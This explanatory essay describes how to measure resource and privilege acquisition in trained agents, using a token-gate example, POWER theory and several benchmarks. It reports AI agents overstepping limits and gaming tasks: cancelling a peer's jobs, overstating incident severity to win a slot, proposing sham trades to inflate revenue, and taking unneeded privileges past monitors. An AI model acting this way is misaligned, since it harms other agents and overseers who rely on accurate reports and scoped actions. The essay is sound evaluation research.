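# Measuring Acquisitiveness in Trained Agents: Excess Holdings, Reachability, Attainable Utility and POWER

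## What is being measured, and an example to measure it on

Acquisitiveness in a trained AI agent is the tendency to gather and keep more resources than a sensible plan for its task requires. The resources may be money, stock, tools, computing power or permissions, and an agent's holdings are the resources it controls at a given moment. A travel-booking agent that ends the day with administrator rights on three servers has holdings that its task does not explain. An agent that keeps a second payment card in case the first one fails also holds more than it strictly needs, but few people would object. Most of the difficulty in measuring acquisitiveness is in distinguishing such reserves from excess.

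Interest in the subject grew out of a dispute about advanced AI. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each hypothesised that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics answered that such fears project human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using the theory of sequential decisions. Most of the quantities that could serve as a score for acquisitiveness come from the same theory.

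### A gate, a market and the theory of sequential decisions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards) presents it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

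Here is a small process of this kind. The agent starts with nothing and collects tokens one at a time, up to five, at a cost of 0.05 each. When it stops, it comes to a gate, which only then displays its fee: 1 token with probability 0.7, 2 tokens with probability 0.2, or 3 tokens with probability 0.1. If the agent holds enough tokens, it pays the fee, passes and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the episode ends at the gate. Beyond the gate is a market with five shops, priced at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. The agent either buys from one shop with its remaining tokens or leaves, and the episode ends. Unspent tokens are not refunded. Because the fee is at least one token, the agent enters the market with at most four and cannot buy from the shop priced 5 in ordinary play.

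The task concerns only the gate, and the agent earns no reward for anything in the market or for holding tokens. The textbook chapter gives a reason for setting up rewards in this way. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because otherwise it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. A reward for tokens would likewise train an agent to collect them, and its large holdings would then show only what its designers had rewarded.

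The state in the gate example consists of the stage the agent has reached, the number of tokens it holds and, once the gate displays it, the fee. We could also suppose that chance fixes the fee before the agent starts and that the fee stays hidden until the gate. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls a problem with a hidden, unchanging parameter a contextual Markov decision process, which is a special case of a partially observable one. The agent then has to act on a belief state, a probability distribution over the things it cannot observe. It learns nothing about the fee before the gate, so the best plan is the same under both descriptions. Including a belief state lets us describe an agent that knows the rules but is wrong about the odds.

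A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probability of taking each action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy. What training aims to increase is the expected return, the sum of the rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The quantity 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the interaction breaks off at the next step. The discount factor matters for acquisitiveness because gathering lowers reward now and brings its benefit later. At γ = 0 an agent weighs only the immediate reward, and in the gate example it would collect nothing. The theory allows γ = 1 when every episode is sure to end. The gate example uses that value, so its returns are plain sums.

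The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. The optimal value, V∗, is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ E[ r + γV∗(s′) ]

The optimal value of a state s is the expected reward for the best action a plus the discounted optimal value of the state s′ that action leads to. Suppose an agent has stopped collecting with two tokens and has not yet seen the fee. It will pass if the fee is 1 or 2, so the optimal value of its state, under the task's reward, is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. With three or more tokens, the optimal value is 1. These values exclude the cost of the tokens because the agent has already paid it.

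### Incentive and disposition

Optimal value depends on the environment and a reward function, not on the agent occupying the state. Any quantity built from optimal values alone therefore describes an incentive, meaning what the environment makes worthwhile. For example, the one-in-ten chance of a fee of 3 gives every agent that approaches the gate an incentive to carry more than a token or two, even if the agent ignores it. A disposition is what a particular trained policy does in the situations it meets and would do in others it might meet.

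Turner and colleagues' definitions concern incentives. The POWER of a state is a normalised average of its optimal value over many reward functions. An action seeks POWER relative to another action when it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Neither definition refers to a trained policy. The theorems describe what optimal policies tend to do across reward functions. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. The textbook chapter likewise calls optimality an ideal that agents can only approximate.

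Researchers have tried to extend the incentive results to agents that training actually produces. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimality. They showed that a decision procedure need only be retargetable, which means, roughly, that changing its parameters (such as the goal it pursues) readily changes which outcome it steers towards. For most parameter settings, such a procedure chooses actions that keep many outcomes open, because more settings steer it towards outcomes those actions can lead to.

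An agent may learn a goal other than its training reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore considered every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and called this collection the training-compatible goal set. They then placed the agent in a state that it never visited in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose shutting down is better under some goal in the set. If we swap the reward that this goal gives to the shutdown state with the reward it gives to a state the agent could revisit indefinitely, the altered goal still fits the training data, because neither state occurred in training. With a discount factor close enough to 1, carrying on is better under the altered goal. If there are n such recurring states, the goals under which carrying on is better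 outnumber those under which shutting down is better by at least n to 1, so with nine recurring states they make up at least nine in ten.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent learns a goal, that no state from training is reachable from the new state, and that the goal is a random draw from the compatible set, although real training procedures surely favour some goals over others. The theorem also concerns shutdown, so an argument about gathering resources would have to show separately which states those resources make reachable. The result gives an evaluator a reason to expect acquisitive policies in some environments and to test for them there, but it does not replace the test.

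A separate line of work measures dispositions directly, under the name of propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define these as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour and contrast them with capabilities, of which more is always better. With a propensity, too little and too much can both do harm. Their example is a choice between a sure $10, a half chance of $30 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected payoff; a reckless agent misses it in one direction and a timid agent in the other. They model the probability of success on an item as a hill:

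P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the ends of the band where success is likely, a sets how steeply the probability of success falls outside that band, σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and A scales the peak to 1. Acquisitiveness in the gate example has this shape because an agent with too few tokens fails at the gate, and one with too many has given something up for tokens that do not help it pass.

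*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities. Two of them come close to acquisitiveness: need for power, the tendency to seek personal impact or control, and the value power, the tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. The test items are multiple-choice questions written by a language model. A second model judged which band each item called for without seeing the intended answer. It matched the intended band exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This checks the questions but, as Romero and colleagues point out, does not estimate any AI system's propensity. Picking an option in a quiz also differs from controlling real tools, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues themselves complain that evaluators often elicit tendencies outside any scenario with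 consequences. Measuring acquisitiveness requires an environment in which the agent can collect something.

### Five agents at the gate

The following agents all face the gate under the rules above.

| Agent | Tokens collected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | Enough for the commonest fee |
| Prudent | 3 | The best number for the task, given the true odds and the cost |
| Misinformed | 5 | Treats fees of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as equally likely |
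| Shopper | 5 | Has a use for the good priced 4, worth 0.5 to it |
| Hoarder | 5 | Collects all it can, whatever the circumstances |

The misinformed agent's only goal is to pass the gate, and it plans well from a wrong belief state. It believes that each further token adds 0.2 to its chance of passing and costs 0.05, so it takes every token on offer.

The shopper has the odds right, but its reward function values the good, which the task's does not. To buy the good priced 4, it must still hold four tokens after paying the fee, which happens only if it brings five and the fee is 1. Going from three tokens to five costs it 0.10 and gains it 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while a fourth token alone would gain it nothing. This agent also shows how a goal can fit the training data and still differ from the task's. If it had trained while the market was shut, it would have collected three tokens every time,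 exactly as the prudent agent does. Its reward function would then have been in the training-compatible set, and its behavior would not have revealed that it values the good until the market opened and it collected two extra tokens.

The hoarder's policy depends on neither the odds nor the market. Training could plausibly produce such a policy. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sketches a future in which agents come to value resources for their own sake because gathering them had improved performance during training, though he calls the scenario implausibly specific. At the gate, an agent trained where fees were high and tokens were free could well turn out this way.

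An evaluator who watches one episode sees three agents arrive with five tokens each. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) states the general problem that several incompatible accounts of what goes on inside a system can fit the same observations, so it avoids inferring intent or drives and limits its claims to what a stated test protocol can measure.

A score can measure how much the agent holds, and on a plain count the misinformed agent, the shopper and the hoarder tie at five tokens. A score can also measure what the holdings would let the agent do, using the states it could reach, its attainable utility (how well it could pursue goals other than its own), its POWER or its empowerment (how much influence its actions have over future states, in bits). But five tokens open the same shops whoever carries them, so the three agents tie again on any such score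 computed from the state alone.

Judging whether the task called for the holdings requires something to compare them with. Reinforcement learning makes such comparisons using regret, which Murphy's overview describes as the difference between the expected reward of the agent's policy and that of a reference policy. For holdings, the natural reference is the prudent reserve, the amount that maximises expected task return given the uncertainty and the cost of acquiring. Excess is whatever the agent holds above that reserve. In the gate example the reserve is three tokens, so the comparison separates the prudent agent from the three agents that take five. Distinguishing those three from one another requires changing their circumstances. The misinformed agent takes three tokens if it is given the true odds, and the shopper takes three if the market is shut, but the hoarder takes five in both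 cases.

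## Counting what an agent holds beyond what its task needs

The simplest score for acquisitiveness is a subtraction. An evaluator takes what the agent holds and subtracts the minimum need, the least that would have been enough to complete the task in the case that actually arose. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the resources to track, each in its own unit: tokens, dollars, units of stock, permissions. An agent can hoard anything left off the list without affecting its score.
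2. Fix the minimum need for each resource before reading the log. The need usually falls during the task, since an agent that has paid a fee no longer needs the money for it.
3. Log the agent's holdings at every step.
4. Subtract the need from the holdings, count a shortfall as zero, and report the gap at its peak, at the end of the task and on average over all steps.

With several resources, the gap at step t is

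E(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, hᵢ(t) − mᵢ(t))

where hᵢ is the agent's holding of resource i, mᵢ is the minimum need for it, and wᵢ is a weight that converts it into a common unit. Taking the maximum with zero stops a shortage of one resource from cancelling a surplus of another. Without it, an agent with too little disk space and far too much money could come out even.

In an episode where the gate fee is 1, the hoarder's holdings rise from 1 to 5 tokens, one at a time, then fall to 4 after it pays. The minimum need is 1 up to the gate and 0 beyond it, so the gaps are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The peak and end readings are both 4, and the average is 2.3. The peak and end readings differ when an agent gives up what it gathered. For example, an agent that takes administrator rights for an hour and drops them before finishing has a high peak and an end reading of zero. The average distinguishes a brief surplus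 from a lasting one, but it depends on the length of the episode, so idle steps before the gathering starts lower it.

### Putting a price on unlike resources

The weights matter as soon as an agent holds more than one kind of thing. Money is the obvious common unit for goods that have a price. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had language models run a simulated vending-machine business with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. They scored each run by its final net worth, which was the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. In *CoffeeBench*, by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), six simulated firms, each run by a language model, grow, roast and sell coffee. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues value stock more cautiously, counting what is left at the end at its cost or its recent market price, whichever is lower.

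The agents could distort the market price used in the valuation. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the two roasting firms a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. The valuation therefore excludes trades between firms that also traded in the opposite direction, and it caps the price of each item. An evaluator who measures holdings in money should use prices that the agent cannot influence.

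Permissions have no market price, so evaluators rank them. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents pick the least capability sufficient for a task, uses a five-level hierarchy. Such a scale puts permissions in order but doesn't measure how far apart the levels are, so it can't justify adding levels together and counting two rights at level 2 as equal to one at level 4. Evaluators should preferably report a separate gap for each kind of resource. If they must give a single figure, they should publish the weights and check whether other plausible weights would change the ranking of the agents.

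The two business simulations value holdings sensibly, but neither can measure excess. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura and colleagues instruct every agent to maximise its net income over 90 simulated days. Net income is revenue plus interest received, less the cost of goods sold, operating costs and interest paid. No amount of profit exceeds what that instruction calls for, so there is no required minimum to subtract. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average in the role of one roaster, while a rule that always waited lost $2,806. The difference reflects business skill, and a model that wanted money would behave the same way as one that was following the instruction. A low figure is not evidence of restraint either. In *Vending-Bench*, GPT-4o turned its $500 into $335 on average because it managed the business badly. Backlund and Petersson present their benchmark as a test of the ability to acquire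 capital, which is a capability rather than a propensity.

Unlike money, stock in these simulations is useful only for making sales. In the *Vending-Bench* run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its storage. An evaluator could measure that surplus by comparing the stock held with what the machine was likely to sell. Net worth doesn't reveal the surplus, because it counts unsold goods at their full wholesale value. Net income in *CoffeeBench* does penalise over-ordering, since roasted beans expire after 21 days, but it combines that loss with the losses from every other business mistake.

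### Possession, use and assignment

An evaluator must also decide whether to count what an agent has or what it uses. Deployed agents often start with far more permissions than their task requires, so a count of possessions mostly measures how the administrator set up the account. To avoid this, the evaluator can count only what the agent has added to its initial holdings, or count what it uses.

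Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, counted how often agents used more privilege than a task required. They applied least privilege, the security rule that a program should work with no more rights than its job requires. Each of their 544 scenarios offers an agent three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent takes a high-privilege tool before it has ruled out all the sufficient low-privilege ones. Six of the eleven models made such a choice within five turns in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

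The evaluators also made the low-privilege tools fail at times, with connection errors unrelated to privilege. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make agents lose confidence in low-privilege tools. This may be reasonable, since an agent that has seen two tools fail has some grounds to doubt the third. The specification still counts such an agent as overreaching because its minimum assumes the errors are temporary, which the agent doesn't know.

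An agent may also not know which tools are powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that FORTIS does not show agents its privilege levels, and tests whether agents choose differently when they can see them. An agent that cannot see the levels is like the misinformed agent at the gate, whose surplus comes from a wrong belief about the fee.

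*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes the set of actions the system permits an agent to take, P, from the set its written assignment covers, D. Organisations grant permissions by role and assign work by task, so P is nearly always larger than D. A violation is an action in P but not in D that changes something belonging to another agent. A program detects violations from the logs without using a language model or guessing at intent.

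In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Each agent can cancel the other's jobs, although it has not been assigned those jobs. Kanchi kept the permissions fixed and varied whether the reward depended on beating the other agent, whether the agent's options included actions on the other's jobs, and whether the descriptions of those options included the gain from such an action. Each cell below is a count out of 52 episodes.

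| Reward | Peer's jobs among the options | Gain stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No | Either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative to peer | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative to peer | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

A count of permissions would give every agent in this table the same score, although the number of episodes with a violation ranges from none to all 52. The unlisted actions remained available as tools throughout, and no model used them. In 347 of the 396 violations in this environment, the agent's reasoning cited the reward formula or its standing against its peer, so these counts partly reflect the environment's incentives. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 committed no violations in 100 episodes between them, although a single cell of ten episodes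 without a violation is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

Kanchi's second environment shows how a scope rule can miss an acquisition. Two agents each handle a security incident, and both need the same escalation slot, which goes to the incident with the higher severity. An agent can win the slot by overstating its own incident's severity. The slot is a holding and the agent has taken it improperly, but the action touches only the agent's own incident, so it lies inside D. A monitor that blocked every action outside the assignment still let a few of these misreports through. When a language model screened each call instead, a misreport in one episode made the other agent miss its deadline. To measure acquisition, an evaluator has to log who holds the slot as well as which records each agent touched.

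### A solver sets the minimum: keys and chests

In a small simulated environment, the evaluator can compute the minimum need exactly. In the classic case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent in a maze was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

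This agent is an actual trained network with the same history as the hoarder. When keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good way to open chests, and the agent kept doing so when keys were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys because they appeared more often than rewards and were correlated with them in training. They reported the agent's average return, which was much lower in the key-rich mazes, and described the surplus keys without counting them. Return alone would not have revealed hoarding, since an agent that got lost would also have scored badly.

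Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the environment with fixed numbers. The ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. If everything is within reach, an agent in a test maze needs only 3 keys and can collect up to 7 more. The researchers added key-rich mazes to the training set in varying proportions. With standard training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until key-rich mazes made up about 10% of the set.

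They also tried training methods that search for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The most flexible of these worked for every non-zero share they tested, but only when a solver supplied the true best return for each maze. When the method had to estimate that return from the best result seen so far, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training did, because agents seldom open many chests by luck where chests are rare. An evaluator who estimates the minimum need from past runs faces the same problem. If no run has finished the task with few holdings, the estimate will be too high and the excess will look too small.

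Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a short detour to pick up several keys can be optimal if it makes opening later chests faster. In a maze with three chests, an agent that reaches the first chest with three keys is therefore not over-collecting. The minimum need at each step has to cover the rest of the task, not only the next move.

Their agents see the whole maze, so it is fair to compare them with a solver that also sees it. When part of the situation is hidden, even the best possible agent falls short of a solver that sees everything, so agents should be compared with the best policy that has the same information. A minimum need computed from the gate's fee uses information that no agent had while it was collecting.

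If no solver is available, a second agent trained under the test conditions can provide the comparison. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) did this in a game where an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. The difference in shields is the surplus, provided that the agent trained on long episodes collects only about as many as the task needs.

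### A judge sets the minimum: SysAdmin

Realistic computer work has no solver, and writing a specification for every task is slow, so evaluators use a judge. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had language models act as administrators of a sandboxed Linux machine. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. They planned to follow the counting procedure by defining the minimum necessary resources and permissions, accepting any escalation the task requires, and measuring the excess. In one task, the model must create a user account with read-only access to the system logs. A model that also edits the machine's privilege settings to give itself unrestricted access without a password exceeds the minimum.

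Each run put a model through ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. In the four conditions, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each of the seven models did ten runs per condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the instructions, the commands and the model's stated reasoning for each task, and marked the actions that the task did not strictly require. The minimum was therefore the judge's own reading of each task. The main result is the share of tasks flagged, which does not measure how much the agent took beyond that minimum. The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. These were 14 with no additions (2.00%), 7 with the threat alone (1.00%), 15 with the notice alone (2.14%) and 15 with both (2.14%).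 These counts are too small to show much about the effect of either addition.

The judge scored each task on five categories of behaviour, not all of which concern holdings. The average scores were 2.38% for environment modification, 0.87% for resource acquisition, 0.34% for self-preservation, 0.27% for increased autonomy and 0.25% for strategic concealment. These are not counts of tasks, which is presumably why the average for environment modification exceeds the overall rate. Resource acquisition and increased autonomy, which covers unneeded privileges, come closest to gathering more than a task needs. Self-preservation covers different conduct. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate below the threshold and went back to repair an earlier task to raise it, and the judge gave this a self-preservation score of 0.8.

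Two human annotators then checked the judge. They reviewed all 51 flags and rejected 11 of them. They also reviewed 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed as benign, agreed with every verdict, sampled more and agreed again. On that basis Azarm and colleagues treated all 2,749 benign verdicts as correct and adjusted the flagged rate with a standard formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

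Here p is the flagged share, q₀ is the proportion of benign tasks that the judge passes, and q₁ is the proportion of real cases that it catches. With q₀ = 2,749/2,760 = 0.996 and q₁ = 1, the overall rate falls to 40/2,800, or 1.43%. Setting q₁ = 1 assumes that the judge missed nothing. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 51 benign verdicts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with mistakes in up to 5.7% of all benign verdicts, or about 157 missed cases, nearly four times the 40 confirmed ones. The further checks lower this upper limit but cannot bring it to zero.

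Azarm and colleagues also ran a positive control in which they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed. This shows that the judge can detect open and repeated power-seeking, but it is weak evidence that the judge would detect an agent taking a single unneeded permission during ordinary work, which is the more likely form of excess.

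That form was also the one the judge was least able to detect. In early trials the judge flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues rewrote its instructions. The final version did not count unneeded use of sudo, the command that runs a program with administrator rights, where this was standard practice. The change makes sense for measuring whether a model is trying to escape control. But it probably excludes the most common case of permissions beyond need, so as a count of those, the 1.82% is closer to a lower bound.

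Other flags came from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for 24 of the 51, and its adjusted rate of 5.56% is more than three times that of any other model. It could see the names of the tasks still to come, and after finishing one it would sometimes start another before receiving the instructions, or invent one. In one run it completed a log summary and then installed two packages for a data-processing job that nobody had requested. Counting them as excess is correct because the real task did not need them, but the model apparently treated the invented job as part of its work. Azarm and colleagues say that Gemini's score would have been lower if they had separated out such hallucinations. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its verdicts on its own transcripts may not be comparable with its verdicts on those of other models.

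The flagged rate also depended on task difficulty, at 1.0% for tasks that a model finished within five turns and 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20. Grok 4 Fast had no flags, but it completed only 31% to 43% of its tasks because it gave up early on the difficult ones. An agent that does little will seldom acquire more than it needs, so excess counts should be reported with task success rates.

### The count at the gate

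The gate example has the same problem in a form we can compute. The minimum need is the fee, which averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 tokens. The table gives each agent's gap, averaged over the three possible fees.

| Agent | Tokens collected | Gap after the gate | Gap averaged over steps | Episodes with any gap | Passes the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
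| Prudent | 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
| Misinformed, shopper, hoarder | 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

An evaluator who flags any positive gap will flag the prudent agent in nine episodes out of ten and will never flag the minimal agent, which fails its task three times in ten. Raising the threshold only partly helps. The prudent agent has a gap of 2 when the fee is 1, and a five-token agent has the same gap when the fee is 3, so no threshold classifies every episode correctly.

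The result also depends on when the evaluator counts the holdings. The gap after the gate is the same for the three agents with five tokens, but the shopper goes on to buy its good whenever the fee is 1. If the evaluator counts when the episode ends, the shopper has 0.8 tokens left on average and looks less acquisitive than the prudent agent, which has 1.6. The evaluator should therefore take the end reading when the task ends, which here is just past the gate.

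The prudent agent holds 1.6 spare tokens because it does not know the fee in advance. A fair count of its excess holdings has to subtract the prudent reserve instead of the minimum need.

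## Working out the reserve a prudent agent would keep

Finding the prudent reserve at the gate means comparing the expected task return for each number of tokens h, which is the chance of passing minus the cost of collecting them:

R(h) = P(fee ≤ h) − c·h

Here c is the cost of one token, which the example sets at 0.05. The table adds two other costs for comparison.

| Tokens | Chance of passing | Return at cost 0.05 | Return at cost 0.15 | Return when tokens are free |
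|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The reserve is three tokens at a cost of 0.05 and two at a cost of 0.15.

An agent that collects tokens one at a time can find the reserve without the table. If it holds h tokens, one more changes the outcome only if the fee is exactly h + 1, so the expected gain from that token is P(fee = h + 1) times the reward of 1. The agent should keep collecting while that gain exceeds c. The gains from the five tokens are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, so if c is 0.05, the agent should stop after the third token.

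This stopping rule looks only one token ahead, so it is reliable only when each token adds no more than the one before. The shopper, whose fourth token is useless without a fifth, would stop at three under this rule and miss a purchase it wanted. Permissions often behave like this, since a password is useless without the address of the server it opens. The general method is to work backwards from the largest possible holding with the Bellman equation:

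V(h) = max{ P(fee ≤ h), V(h + 1) − c }

The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of collecting another token. Working backward from V(5) = 1 gives values of 1, 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 tokens. Collecting is better than stopping until the agent holds three tokens, and V(0) equals the return of 0.85 in the table.

### Newsvendors, safety stock and savings

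Operations researchers have studied this trade-off since the 1950s as the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys q papers in the morning at c each, sells them at p each and throws away what is left. An extra paper earns p if demand exceeds q, and it costs c either way. The newsvendor should therefore buy more while p·P(demand > q) > c, and stop at the smallest q for which

P(demand ≤ q) ≥ (p − c)/p

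The ratio on the right is the critical fractile, cᵤ/(cᵤ + cₒ), where cᵤ is the cost of being one unit short and cₒ is the cost of having one unit too many.

The gate differs from the newsvendor problem because an agent that is even one token short loses the whole reward, whereas a newsvendor loses only one sale for each missing paper. At costs of 0.05 and 0.15 per token, the newsvendor rule happens to give the correct reserves of three and two tokens. At a cost of 0.25, it still recommends two tokens, because the chance that the fee exceeds 1 is 0.3. But the second token helps only if the fee is exactly 2, which has a probability of 0.2, so the correct reserve is one. An evaluator should derive the reserve from the task's own payoffs rather than use the newsvendor formula.

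When stock carries over from week to week, the usual solution is a base-stock policy. The manager fixes a target S and each week orders whatever brings the stock on hand plus the stock in transit up to it. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, a benchmark in which language models order stock for an electronics importer, use the textbook target

S = μL + zσ√L

where μ is the average weekly demand, σ its standard deviation, L the number of weeks an order must cover, and z the number of standard deviations that the critical fractile calls for. A missed sale in their simulation costs $20 and holding a unit for a week costs $1, so the fractile is 20/21 and z is about 1.67. With μ = 20, σ = 4 and L = 4, the target is about 93 units, of which 80 cover expected demand and 13 are safety stock. In about 19 four-week stretches out of 20, some of that stock is left over. The safety stock shrinks to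 nothing as σ falls to zero, and this dependence on uncertainty is the most useful thing to test in an agent.

Economists reached a similar result for households, under the name of precautionary saving. Miles Kimball's 1990 paper, *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, considers a saver with utility function u who faces a small risk with variance σ² to future consumption. The saver behaves as if future consumption were certain but lower by a premium of

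ψ ≈ ½σ² · (−u‴/u″)

Kimball called the ratio in brackets prudence. Take a saver with logarithmic utility who will consume either 80 or 120, with equal odds. The ratio is 2/100 and the variance is 400, so ψ is 4. This saver values an extra unit of savings exactly as much as someone who is certain of consuming 96, so they save more than someone who is certain of 100.

Christopher Carroll's buffer-stock model, from the 1990s, puts a prudent saver with uncertain income into a long life and adds a preference for spending early. The two motives balance at a target ratio m* of wealth to long-run income, at which the expected ratio next period equals the present one:

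E[mₜ₊₁ | mₜ = m*] = m*

The saver builds up wealth when it is below the target and spends it down when it is above. A base-stock manager with too much stock likewise orders nothing until sales have used up the excess. Both models imply that a prudent agent will stop gathering after a windfall, whereas a hoarder will carry on.

Kimball's saver and the newsvendor keep reserves for different reasons. The newsvendor maximises expected profit and is indifferent to risk, while the saver keeps a reserve because a loss does more harm when consumption is low. The prudent reserve defined here follows the newsvendor, since it maximises expected task return. At a token cost of 0.15, two tokens give a return of 0.70 nine times in ten and −0.30 otherwise, while three tokens give 0.55 for certain. A cautious agent might reasonably take the third token, even though this lowers its average return by 0.05.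 An evaluator who wants to allow for caution has to decide how much to allow before seeing the results. No amount of caution justifies a fourth token, because three already guarantee passage.

### Scoring the distance

Once the reserve is known, an evaluator can measure an agent's distance from it in tokens or in lost return.

| Agent | Tokens | Distance from the reserve | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
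| Minimal | 1 | −2 | 0.20 |
| Prudent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformed, shopper, hoarder | 5 | +2 | 0.10 |

Lost return alone would rank the minimal agent as the worst of the five, although it is the least acquisitive. Return is also insensitive to a small excess. In the newsvendor problem, *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives a formula for the loss from ordering a units instead of the optimal a*, and for an order above the optimum it reduces to

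loss = (cᵤ + cₒ) · ∫ (F(z) − q) dz, from a* to a

where F(z) is the probability that demand is at most z and q is the critical fractile. Just above the optimum F(z) is close to q, so the first surplus units cost almost nothing. An evaluator should therefore report the signed distance in units as the measure of excess, and the lost return as the measure of how much it cost.

The distance from the reserve should show whether the agent held too much or too little, and the reserve should be calculated from what the agent could have known when it acted. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a set of inventory tasks for language models, scored repeated ordering by the square root of the summed squared differences between the orders placed and the optimal ones, so an order of ten too many counts the same as one of ten too few. The optimal orders were calculated using the demand that actually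 occurred, which makes them closer to a minimum need than to a reserve.

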